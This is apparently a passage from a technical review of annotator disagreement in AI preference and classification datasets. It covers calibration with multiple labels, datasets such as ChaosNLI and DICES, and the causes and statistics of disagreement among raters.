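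None of these experiments used preference data, and a standard reward model would need changes to do the same thing. Bradley-Terry treats two votes on a comparison as independent once the scores are fixed, so V is always zero. For example, if the model predicts a 0.5 chance that one vote goes to A, it predicts a 0.25 chance that two votes do. To predict pairs, a reward model would need another output, perhaps the probability that two annotators disagree, and training data with two labels on many comparisons. The Brier calculation needs second labels only on a test sample.

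### What two labels leave out

Pairs of labels determine the average of p(1 − p) in a group, but different mixtures of comparisons can have the same average. Suppose every comparison in one group splits people 75 to 25, with half favoring A and half favoring B. In another group, three quarters of the comparisons split people evenly and the rest are unanimous, again half for each response. Two annotators disagree on 37.5% of comparisons in both groups. A third label doesn't distinguish the groups in this example, because both are evenly balanced between A and B. With four labels, annotators split 2–2 on 21% of comparisons in the first group and 28% in the second. A developer who wants to know whether disagreement is spread evenly over a dataset or concentrated in some of its comparisons therefore needs more than two labels per comparison.

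Ahdritz and colleagues extend the pair method to any number of labels, k. For each item, their model predicts a mixture of possible vote shares, such as equal chances of 0.95 and 0.05. The model is higher-order calibrated if, among items with the same predicted mixture, the true vote shares follow that mixture. Its estimate of label ambiguity then equals the group's true average ambiguity, and its estimate of model uncertainty equals the true spread of vote shares around their mean. Because true vote shares can't be observed, the paper uses a weaker condition that a developer can check, which is that the model correctly predicts how often each possible split of k votes occurs. For two-way labels, even if a model meets this condition perfectly, its predicted vote shares can be off by an average of up to 35 percentage points when k is 2 and up to 5 points when k is 100.

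These are worst-case limits, and the number of labels needed in practice depends on how the developer measures ambiguity. With k labels per item, the vote counts determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. Two labels are therefore enough to determine the average of p(1 − p), which has no power of p above 2. Entropy contains all the higher powers, so no fixed number of labels determines its average exactly. Under the paper's guarantee for entropy, halving the permitted error requires about 2.6 times as many labels per item, and the required number of items grows exponentially with the number of labels per item.

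Even for pairs, the paper's formula requires about 74,000 pairs in each group of items with the same prediction to guarantee an estimate of 4p(1 − p) to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. A standard survey sample-size calculation gives about 400 pairs for the same precision. The paper's figure is larger because its proof is based on the full distribution of vote counts and uses cautious bounds, so a developer who only wants the average ambiguity can safely use the smaller figure.

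For their main experiment, Ahdritz and colleagues trained an image classifier on ordinary single labels and left it unchanged afterwards. They sorted half of the CIFAR-10H images into up to 100 groups according to the classifier's top category and its confidence. For each group they recorded the mixture of vote counts in samples of k labels per image, and used it as the prediction for new images in the same group. The average error in the estimated entropy fell steadily as k increased:

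| Labels per image | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated ambiguity | 0.501 | 0.307 | 0.158 | 0.088 | 0.026 |

Accuracy stayed at 91% throughout, since the extra labels changed only the estimate of uncertainty. By this measure, two labels per image did no better than an ensemble of eight networks trained on single labels, which had an error of 0.308. But much of the error with few labels per image comes from using entropy. Two matching labels count as zero ambiguity, and the method has no equivalent of the simple correction available for p(1 − p). The result for 50 labels looks somewhat better than it should, because the "true" distribution was itself a count of about 50 labels.

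The size of these errors is also puzzling. With one label per image, the method always estimates zero ambiguity, so its average error should equal the dataset's average entropy. The paper reports an average entropy of 0.17 but an error of 0.501, perhaps because the averaging gave more weight to the ambiguous groups. The two figures do match, at about 0.6, on FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces in which ten people judged each expression. The error there fell to 0.349 with two labels, 0.139 with four and 0.041 with ten. A network trained to predict the vote counts directly did worse, with an error of 0.355 at four labels.

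Like Johnson and colleagues, Ahdritz and colleagues did not study preference learning. They added labels to a fixed set of images and leave open whether the same money would have been better spent on more images.

### How well the two scores separate in practice

Most ensembles are built from data with only one label per item. Their developers split the entropy of the predictions, as described earlier, and take the two parts as estimates of label ambiguity and model uncertainty. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, tested this on facial expressions. They trained five image models on the majority label from ten votes per face and compared both scores with how much the voters disagreed. The rank correlation with disagreement was 0.657 for the ambiguity score and 0.586 for the model-uncertainty score. The confidence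 intervals don't overlap, so the difference is real, but the model-uncertainty score, which is supposed to measure gaps in what the model has learned, was nearly as good at identifying faces that people disagreed on.

The team also corrupted the images with noise, blur and other damage, which should raise model uncertainty and leave ambiguity mostly unchanged. Both scores rose. They distinguished damaged images from clean ones about equally well, at 0.599 for model uncertainty and 0.587 for ambiguity, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model-uncertainty score did better on severe damage (0.699) and on pictures that weren't faces (0.754).

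Inoshita and Ueno suggest using the scores to reject unfamiliar images and keep ambiguous faces, which a system should report as ambiguous. A threshold on model uncertainty that rejected 70% of the damaged images kept 18% of the ambiguous faces, compared with 9.8% for a threshold on a single model's confidence. They present this as a 1.8-fold improvement, but rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. On this test, the model-uncertainty score rejected a larger share of the ambiguous faces (82%) than of the damaged images (70%). A developer who used a similar score to decide where a reward model needs more data might mostly select comparisons on which people disagree.

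Even a perfect model-uncertainty score would correlate somewhat with human disagreement, because model uncertainty should be higher for vote shares near 0.5, which take more labels to estimate. The correlation alone therefore can't show that a score has failed.

Training the ambiguity score on disagreement helps, at least on some data. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents a text classifier that has a separate output for ambiguity and takes model uncertainty from the spread of an ensemble. On restaurant reviews, the ambiguity output had a correlation of 0.785 with the annotators' uncertainty when it was trained on that uncertainty, and 0.356 when it wasn't. The result is weaker evidence about disagreement than it looks, because the paper measures annotators' uncertainty by the share who answered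 "unknown" to questions about things like a restaurant's noise level. If a review never mentions noise and every annotator answers "unknown", the review counts as highly ambiguous although nobody disagrees. On a dataset of emotions, the trained output's correlation was only 0.198. The spread of the ensemble had a correlation of about 0.3 with the classifier's mistakes on the reviews and 0.1 or less on the emotions.

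Without such training, a model's uncertainty may have little to do with disagreement between people. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compared 11 measures of difficulty on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Two came from human votes and nine from the behavior of 29 models. The two human measures agreed closely with each other. The best model-based measure had a correlation of 0.44 with them, and computing it required the majority label. For the average entropy of the models' predictions, the usual estimate of label ambiguity, the correlation reached 0.39 for a group of small models on one dataset but was −0.01 for models of the same family on a second dataset.

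Mickus and colleagues had trained these models on majority labels. They expected soft labels to fix the problem and tried them on a dataset of sentiment judgements with five votes per text. Soft labels closed only part of the gap, raising the correlation for average entropy among the larger models from 0.12 to 0.20. However, five votes give only a rough measure of disagreement, which limits how high any correlation can go, and the team did not tune its models individually.

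Second labels test a reward model's ensemble more directly than these correlations do. A developer can sort held-out comparisons by the ensemble's spread, collect a second label on a random sample at each level, and calculate the squared error there by subtracting half the annotators' disagreement rate from the Brier score. Suppose that where the members disagree most, the Brier score is 0.24 and the second annotator differs from the first on 45% of comparisons. The squared error is then only 0.015, with a standard error of about 0.006 for a sample of 2,000, so new training labels could do little to improve these predictions. If the score is 0.20 where the members agree, and annotators differ on only 15% of comparisons, the squared error is 0.125. The ensemble would then be wrong mainly where it seems most certain, and a developer who used its spread to decide where to collect data would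 choose comparisons where new labels help little.

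## Datasets with fifty or more labels per item

Two labels per item are enough to estimate how much people disagree across a group of comparisons. With fifty or a hundred, a developer can see whether disagreement on a single item decreases as more people answer. The earliest datasets with this many labels cover natural language inference rather than preference comparisons. In this task, annotators decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, usually by choosing between "definitely true", "definitely false" and "neither". Researchers typically collected about five labels per item for this task and kept the majority label.

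### Fifty judgements per sentence pair

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed every pair to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Annotators rated each pair on a slider from −50 (the hypothesis was definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). After the researchers removed unreliable annotators and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 judgements each. They also rescaled each person's answers to a common mean and spread, so that a habit of using the ends of the slider would not count as disagreement.

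If disagreement is only noise around one true answer, the judgements on a pair should form a single peak, wide or narrow. If readers hold different interpretations, there should be two or more peaks. The team fitted a single-peak model and a model that allowed several peaks to most of the judgements on each pair, then checked which better predicted ten held-back judgements. Most pairs had one peak, but in 20% of pairs a second peak had a weight of more than a fifth, and the model with extra peaks tended to predict the held-back judgements better. In one disputed pair, people differed over whether swatting something is always forceful.

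The held-back judgements came from different people, so these second humps are unlikely to be accidents of a small sample. More annotators from the same marketplace would measure the size of each hump more exactly but would not merge the humps. The 20% figure is only a rough count of real disputes, because a wide single hump counts as noise even if it contains real differences of opinion, and a sentence that a third of people misread in the same way counts as a real dispute.

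Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also divided the slider into ranges to compare the new judgements with each dataset's original labels. The new majority differed from the original label on 21% to 35% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The slider format probably caused some of these differences.

Annotators disagreed more when they had more context. The team took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced one word with a related one, and asked whether the new sentence followed from the old. Some annotators saw only the two words, others saw the two sentences, and others saw the whole paragraph around the original sentence. The variance of the judgements rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, most people who saw only the words agreed that "boating" may or may not imply "picnicking". Among those who read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group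 thought that it ruled picnicking out, while a smaller group thought that it might or might not.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory, because a paragraph takes more effort to read and tired annotators give more scattered answers. But scattered answers should widen a hump, not create a second one, and the evidence for extra humps was also stronger with sentences than with single words, though it did not increase further with paragraphs. They suggest that bare words have default readings that most people share, while a paragraph gives people more to interpret. This doesn't conflict with the earlier example of a prompt about inflation, where adding "for a ten-year-old" might increase agreement, because those words narrow the question, while a paragraph about a canal leaves open how strictly to read "follows from".

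### A hundred labels per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels on each of 4,645 items to build ChaosNLI. Two parts of the dataset come from older inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and contain only items on which three of the five original annotators chose the majority label. The third part, αNLI, is an entire test set, with no selection for disagreement. Its annotators read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explains how the beginning led to the end. This part is the closest to a preference comparison because it has only two options.

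For 200 items from each part, a separate group of annotators supplied another hundred labels.

| Part | Items | Original labels per item | Majority changed with 100 labels | Majority matched in two groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, disputed items | 1,514 | 5 | 25% | 94% |
| MNLI, disputed items | 1,599 | 5 | 32% | 86% |
| αNLI, all items | 1,532 | 1 | 11% | 97% |

The rates of 25% and 32% apply only to disputed items. If no majority would have changed among the items that nobody relabelled, the changes affect 3.8% of the full SNLI set and 5.1% of the full MNLI set, each of which has about 10,000 items. Small samples could account for most of the changes, since under the uniform prior used earlier, a 3–2 vote between two answers leaves a 34% chance that most people favor the losing one.

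Collecting a hundred labels settled one of two disputed SNLI items and left the other evenly split. In one item, a person glides at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. In the other, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original annotators voted 3–2 in both cases that the hypothesis was true. With a hundred labels, the parachute item split 50–50 between "true" and "neither", while the headphones item went 93–7 for "neither". The hundred labels made both estimates precise, but only the headphones dispute turned out to be the result of having just five votes.

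The seven remaining votes on the headphones may be careless mistakes rather than sincere disagreement. Nie and colleagues mixed in check items on which more than 95% of people had given the same answer, and their annotators got about 92% of these right. Carelessness at that rate could produce seven dissenting votes but not fifty. The team could not rely on extra votes to remove careless labels, so it screened the annotators. On the inference task, 40% of applicants failed an entry test, and the team later blocked another 14% for poor accuracy on items with known answers.

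The two groups of a hundred gave very similar vote shares. Nie and colleagues measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. The average distance was 0.04 on αNLI, 0.06 on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI. Random sampling from a single population would produce distances of roughly 0.04 with two possible answers and 0.06 with three, so the groups differed only slightly more than expected by chance. They still chose different majority labels on 14% of the MNLI items. Many of these items are probably close to tied, so a few votes can change the majority label. A developer may never get a stable majority label on such items, although the vote share is already stable.

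Five votes were nonetheless a good guide to which items were in dispute. In a pilot, the team collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items that all five original annotators had labeled the same way. The average entropy was 0.31 bits, equivalent to a 94–6 split, compared with 0.80 bits, or about 76–24, on the disputed SNLI items.

### How models did on agreed and disputed items

Nie and colleagues tested nine language models from 2018 to 2020, including several versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The models chose the majority label about 90% of the time on the items annotators agreed on most and about 50% of the time on those they agreed on least. That drop overstates the models' weakness, because even a second group of a hundred people doesn't always reproduce the majority label on an evenly split item.

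The models' probabilities are a fairer test, since a model could in principle predict a 50–50 split exactly. On the MNLI items, guessing one third for each answer would have come closer to the human vote shares than any of the nine models did. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had found a similar problem with BERT, even on pairs where it chose the majority answer. BERT's confidence depended more on its training dataset than on how much people disagreed about a pair.

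These models are out of date, but newer ones have not solved the problem. The 32 language models that Li, Yu and Li tested in 2026 estimated the spread of human labels only about as well as two to four people would. Researchers still use ChaosNLI to test whether models can match human vote shares, for example in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

### Safety ratings from more than a hundred people

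Disagreement over sentence meaning might not carry over to judgements about chatbots, where values matter more. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. One part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. The other has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people in the United States. The team removed 19 of these raters for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

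The annotators answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and other policy violations. A "yes" to any question counted as an "unsafe" rating for the conversation. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Disagreement remained high despite the large number of ratings. Aroyo and colleagues say they can't yet fully separate sincere differences of belief from careless answers and badly designed questions.

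Racial and ethnic groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but the ranking depended on the measure. Measured by the share who gave the most popular answer, White annotators agreed most and multiracial annotators agreed least. Latine annotators agreed most on a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The two rankings can differ if, for example, members of one group rate nearly everything safe, because they would then agree often by chance.

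The 350 conversations also have labels from trust and safety experts, who write the rating guidelines. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. Random errors should be more evenly split, so the experts seem to apply a stricter standard. Adding another hundred raters from the same crowd would therefore probably not change the gap much.

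### How many raters a stable estimate needs

Aroyo and colleagues left the ideal number of annotators to future work. If 33% of the population would call a conversation unsafe, the earlier formula for a vote share gives a standard error of 21 percentage points with five annotators and 5 with a hundred.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how many ratings it takes to tell a better model from a worse one. They repeatedly drew random sets of conversations and annotators from the 350-conversation part of DICES. They also simulated two models, one whose ratings followed the human pool and one with 30% of its ratings randomly altered, and recorded how many ratings a statistical test needed to identify the better model.

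When the test compared full distributions of ratings, 1,000 ratings in total were enough, and 100 annotators on each of 10 conversations worked best. Comparing only the most common label took 5,000 ratings, ideally from 40 annotators on each of 125 conversations. On a dataset of toxic comments, one annotator per comment was often best for comparing the most common label. The best number of annotators per item therefore depends on the data and on what the developer wants to know.

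Pandita and colleagues also found that ignoring the correlation between one person's ratings of different items makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the test based on the most common label, doing so lowered the p-value from 0.045 to 0.019.

### Which population a vote share describes

The 104 DICES annotators do not represent the United States, because Aroyo and colleagues recruited them to compare demographic groups. The team aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latine and White annotators in each of three age groups, and only 25 of the final 104 were White. Suppose that 20% of White people and 40% of everyone else would call a certain conversation unsafe. About 35% of the DICES pool would then call it unsafe, compared with 28% of a population that is 60% White. As with the earlier pool that had learned to reward detail, recruiting more annotators in the same proportions would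 make the 35% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 28%.

A developer who knows each annotator's group can reweight the votes to match another population, but each group's estimate uses only some of the votes and is therefore less precise. In this example, the standard error is 8 points for the 25 White annotators and between 5 and 6 for the other 79. The 20-point difference between them has a standard error of nearly 10, so a hundred ratings on one conversation are barely enough to detect a large gap. The reweighted figure describes the new population only if the annotators resemble the rest of their group, and people who take online rating jobs may not.

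A vote share means little until the developer specifies whose judgement it should represent. A safety team may want the judgement of experts, and a company may want that of its users in a particular country. The developer can't choose between these populations by collecting more labels, and the choice may change the majority label, as it did on a third of the DICES conversations.

People within a specified population still disagree. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Disagreement was highest on prompts of moderate to fairly high harm, such as one asking which objects academic literature most often documents in self-harm. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% when the model allowed traits to interact, while features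 of the prompts explained 27%. Much of the variance comes from some prompts being plainly more harmful than others, which limits how much any personal trait could explain. Still, people with similar traits often disagreed.

Some of this disagreement is stable from one prompt to the next. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 a person's ratings of 100 prompts, it predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points. When they gave it the group's average ratings instead, the error was about 26 points. If people differed only by random error, their own past ratings should not have helped. Part of the gain may come from learning that some people give high numbers to everything, which would not affect a comparison between two responses.

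### Preferences from nationally representative samples

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey with the strongest design so far for measuring how a population divides over chatbot responses. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each country's sample matched its population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched on race. Every participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts in a local language and chose the best of four responses to each. For most prompts, one response leaned towards traditional or survival values, one leaned towards secular or self-expression values, and one was balanced. The fourth was the default answer of the language model Llama 3.3.

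Each prompt received about 5,000 choices on average, so the sampling error of a vote share is less than one percentage point, but the choices remained divided. Zhang and colleagues scored each participant on two value dimensions. In all five countries, the scores clustered around the balanced position, with a substantial share of people on every side of it. Some of that spread is chance, because each score is based on only about seven prompts. Someone who picked at random among the three curated responses would average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.15.

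The survey has many labels per prompt but covers only 60 prompts. The same team's open dataset, Community Alignment, is broader, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts. With ten labels, the standard error of a vote share can be as high as 16 percentage points, so this dataset is better for measuring average disagreement than for estimating how people divide on a particular prompt.

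Zhang and colleagues also found that disagreement between annotators can stay hidden when the responses they compare are too similar. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, adding annotators won't reveal that difference. The team sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models, and on average only 15% of the sets included a response that leaned towards traditional values. When the team instead asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Replacing one of two similar responses would therefore help a developer find this kind of disagreement more than adding annotators would.

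## Why annotators disagree about chatbot responses

When four annotators split two against two on a comparison, whether a fifth is worth paying for depends on why they disagree. A more careful annotator could correct the result if two of the four missed a mistake in one response. But if the two sides had different readers in mind, another label will only add to one side. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that ran the five-country survey, looked for the reasons annotators disagreed in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They collected no new labels but, with the help of the datasets' creators, released each annotator's own judgements. Earlier releases had given only the combined result.

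### Which comparisons count as disputed

MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four annotators. They chose a response or declared a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. All 189 annotators came from the recruitment site Prolific. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons with three to five annotators each, drawn from roughly 1,000 people in the United States recruited by Scale AI. They rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between responses. Zhang's team subtracted one score from the other, treating a difference of 1 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. The team also restored the high-disagreement comparisons that the original release of HelpSteer2 had left out.

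A comparison has "diverging preferences" if the annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. This is true of 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses.

These shares depend on how many annotators each comparison had. Suppose 90% of people prefer A in every comparison. Two annotators would split on 18% of comparisons, four on 34% and ten on 65%. A developer who adds annotators will therefore find more disputed comparisons even if people's preferences stay the same. The 39% figure is for four annotators and would be higher with ten.

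Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which doesn't have this problem because it works on pairs of annotators. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the two annotators' answers were unrelated. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The version in the paper squares the distance between two answers, so a two-step difference on the scale counts four times as much as a one-step difference. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so disagreement was about 73% and 61% of what unrelated answers would produce.

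Annotators can have a low kappa even when they rarely disagree. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators gave the same answer on 199 of 200 items and had a kappa of 0. One accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, so their agreement was exactly what chance would produce given how rarely either rejected an item. In preference data, kappa will also be low if the two responses are usually about equally good, even when the annotators are careful.

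### The causes and what another annotator would add

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen disputed comparisons from each dataset to build a list of causes. Three of the researchers then coded another 50 from each.

| Cause | Example of a prompt | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Pretend to be a PostgreSQL server | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Is a gold or a silver necklace the better gift? | 38% | 44% |
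| Format | How do two regional styles of hot pot differ? | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | What is "Schrödinger's cat"? | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal, for safety | What are acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet? | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal, for lack of ability | A sum written in garbled characters | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, one refuses | Design a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
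| Both responses refuse | Why are Latinos privileged? | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | Which algorithm finds a generator of a group modulo n? | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a comparison can have several causes of disagreement. For example, one answer about the necklace is 356 words and the other is 53, but the longer one is also a numbered list, so annotators could have disagreed about length, format or both. The four refusal rows probably overlap the most, because two give the reason for a refusal and the other two describe how the responses differ.

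For the PostgreSQL prompt, one response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so an even split is a sign that the prompt needs another sentence to clarify it. A fifth annotator would help to show which reading is more common, which is useful if the developer wants the model to follow that reading by default. But a vote doesn't record which reading the annotator had in mind, and no number of votes will show what this particular user wanted.

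Disagreements about complexity also often arise, though less obviously, because the prompt doesn't make clear what the user needs. For example, one explanation of Schrödinger's cat brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, while another kept to the absurd consequences. Which is better depends on what the user already knows, and the user's only hint is that they overheard the term. Some disputes about length are probably similar, because someone in a hurry and someone doing research want different answers to a question about necklaces.

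Other disputes about length and format would remain even if the annotators knew exactly who was asking. For these, more annotators would improve the estimate of how opinion is split. But a preference for short answers affects thousands of comparisons, so a developer would usually learn more about it from labels on different prompts than from a tenth label on the necklaces. The choice between the two versions of the bean recipe is a matter of taste, so more labels can only show what share of annotators prefer each one.

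With refusals, more annotators would again measure a split, but the split may not affect what the developer does. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often apply a fixed policy to such cases, for example refusing whenever any user thinks the model should. Under that policy, a few more annotators might include one who favors refusal, but it makes no difference whether the vote is 60–40 or 70–30. The garbled sum, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", is different because its answer can be checked. It equals 20, so the response that called it impossible to evaluate was wrong.

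The last row of the table covers mistakes in the responses themselves. For example, one answer to the question about generators recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers, not generators. An annotator who overlooked this would presumably withdraw the vote after checking, so the vote counts as an annotation error. It would not be an error if the annotator had noticed a small slip and still judged the response better overall. Another label is more likely to correct earlier ones here than for any other cause of disagreement, provided the new annotator can spot the mistake. If most of the pool would miss it, asking one mathematician would help more than asking ten more annotators from the pool.

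### How far to trust the frequencies

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error. By their count, more than 75% of the disputes involve factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt. The examples make this conclusion believable, but the percentages are rough.

The samples are small. The paper does not state whether the percentages come from the 100 comparisons or the 50. Nearly all are even numbers, which suggests 50, because each comparison would then count for two percentage points, although the single 5% doesn't fit. With 50 comparisons, the 38% for verbosity has a standard error of about 7 points, and the gap between 20% and 32% for format could easily be chance. The gap in refusals is too large to be easily explained by chance. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness,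 which probably explains much of that gap.

The coders also disagreed about why the annotators had disagreed. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when the full set of causes had to match. On a measure that gives credit for partly matching sets, agreement was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively.

A more serious problem is that the team coded only disputed comparisons. Almost any two chatbot responses differ in length, so a coder who looks for a difference in length will usually find one. If comparisons with unanimous votes differ in length just as often, the 38% is weak evidence about what caused the disputes. The list also has no category for accidental errors. If an annotator clicked on the wrong response in the necklace comparison, the coders would see a split vote on two answers of very different lengths and would reasonably attribute the split to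 verbosity.

Some of the disagreement may come from individual annotators changing their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. In the 29 comparisons where they had first called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 (59%), which is hard to distinguish from chance. Ten people is a very small sample, but if individuals often change their minds within days, four annotators with identical leanings would still split on many comparisons. Zhang's definition of divergence excludes comparisons where nobody had more than a slight preference, so it should remove some of this inconsistency. Some will remain, because a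 comparison qualifies if even one annotator has a significant preference.

### Asking the same people in two formats

If annotators disagree because of the two responses themselves, they should still disagree when the question is asked differently. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 comparisons from Anthropic's preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The annotators were 33 students in a graduate computer science course, two per comparison. At one time, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. At another, they saw both responses and chose the better one or neither. If they chose one, they marked it as "a little" or "much" better.

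The two students disagreed about as much when they rated responses separately (kappa 0.48) as when they chose between them directly (kappa 0.43). Their ratings implied opposite preferences in 14% of comparisons, and their direct choices were opposite in 19%. Developers usually prefer direct choices because they consider them more reliable, but this experiment doesn't support that.

However, the two students disagreed on mostly different comparisons in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a judgement ambiguous if the students were at least three steps apart, which happened for about 10% of the ratings and 13% of the direct choices. The size of the disagreement in one format correlated only weakly (0.2) with its size in the other. The overlap between the two ambiguous sets was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Two unrelated sets of about these sizes would overlap by roughly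 0.11, so the comparison itself matters somewhat. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the experimental design than on the individual comparison.

That conclusion goes further than the data allow, because a single pair of labels is a very poor measure of how disputed a comparison is. Suppose half the comparisons divide people 95 to 5 and the other half 60 to 40, and that the format makes no difference. Two independent annotators would disagree on 9.5% of the first group and 48% of the second. If a developer had two new annotators label every comparison, disagreement in the first round would correlate at only 0.18 with disagreement in the second.

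In the actual experiment, the same two students judged each comparison both times, so lasting differences between them should have raised the correlation. It stayed low, which suggests that many of their differences did not last. The change of format may be the reason, but the students may also have changed their answers just because they were judging the comparison a second time. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no student judged a comparison twice in the same format. Students gave the same answer (A, B or neither) in both formats 60% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where the format stayed the same, participants repeated their preference 68% of the time. The people and the responses were different, but the two figures are close enough that the change of format may have had only a small effect.

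The choice of annotators limits the result in other ways. The students had an hour of training and deliberately generic instructions to judge "quality", with no definition of the term. Some of their disputes may therefore have been about what to judge, and a commercial project with detailed guidelines might have fewer. Each student judged about 40 comparisons, so one careless student could make a whole batch look ambiguous.

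Dsouza and Kovatchev also checked whether language models disagree about the same comparisons as people, since that would give developers a cheap way to find disputed items. They inferred each model's preference from the probabilities it assigned to the two responses. Disagreement between pairs of models had a correlation of about 0.1 with disagreement between students, and the overlap of ambiguous items was below 0.07. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so this may not hold for current ones.

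### When relabelling only seems to help

The team next pooled the two formats, which gave every comparison four labels, to see whether the extra labels would settle the ambiguous cases. To measure agreement among more than two labels, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared distance between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average squared distance between labels drawn at random from all the items. Alpha is 1 if everyone agrees on every item, 0 if labels on the same item are on average as far apart as labels drawn at random, and negative if they are further apart.

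| Comparisons | Direct choices only | Both formats pooled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Not ambiguous | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Ambiguous | −0.69 | −0.11 |

On the ambiguous comparisons, alpha rose from −0.69 to −0.11, but a value just below zero still means no agreement. Most, perhaps all, of the rise comes from how the researchers selected the comparisons.

If only the winning response is recorded, and not the strength of preference, alpha rose from −0.99 to −0.19. The direct choices run from −2 (A is much better) to 2 (B is much better), so two students who are three steps apart must have chosen different responses. Labels on the same ambiguous comparison therefore always differ, while labels drawn at random from all these comparisons differ about half the time. Alpha must then be close to 1 − 1/0.5 = −1, whatever the responses are like.

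Suppose each of these comparisons gets two more labels, both chosen by coin toss. Four labels make six pairs. The original pair always differs, and each of the other five differs half the time, so the average is 3.5/6, or 0.58. Alpha becomes 1 − 0.58/0.5, or about −0.17, so random labels would have raised alpha as much as the second format did. If both students had repeated their first choices, four of the six pairs would differ and alpha would be −0.33. The reported −0.19 is closer to the coin-toss result, though a mixture of random and repeated choices could also produce it. For the full scores, under plausible assumptions about their spread, random labels would also bring alpha to roughly −0.17. The students' second answers would then explain only the small remaining part of the rise to −0.11.

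The fall from 0.72 to 0.55 on the other comparisons is the same effect in reverse. The researchers had picked comparisons on which two labels happened to be close, but the new labels were not selected this way. Likewise, the paper's finding that agreement is high once the ambiguous comparisons are removed doesn't show that the remaining data are good, because removing the largest disagreements will raise agreement in any dataset.

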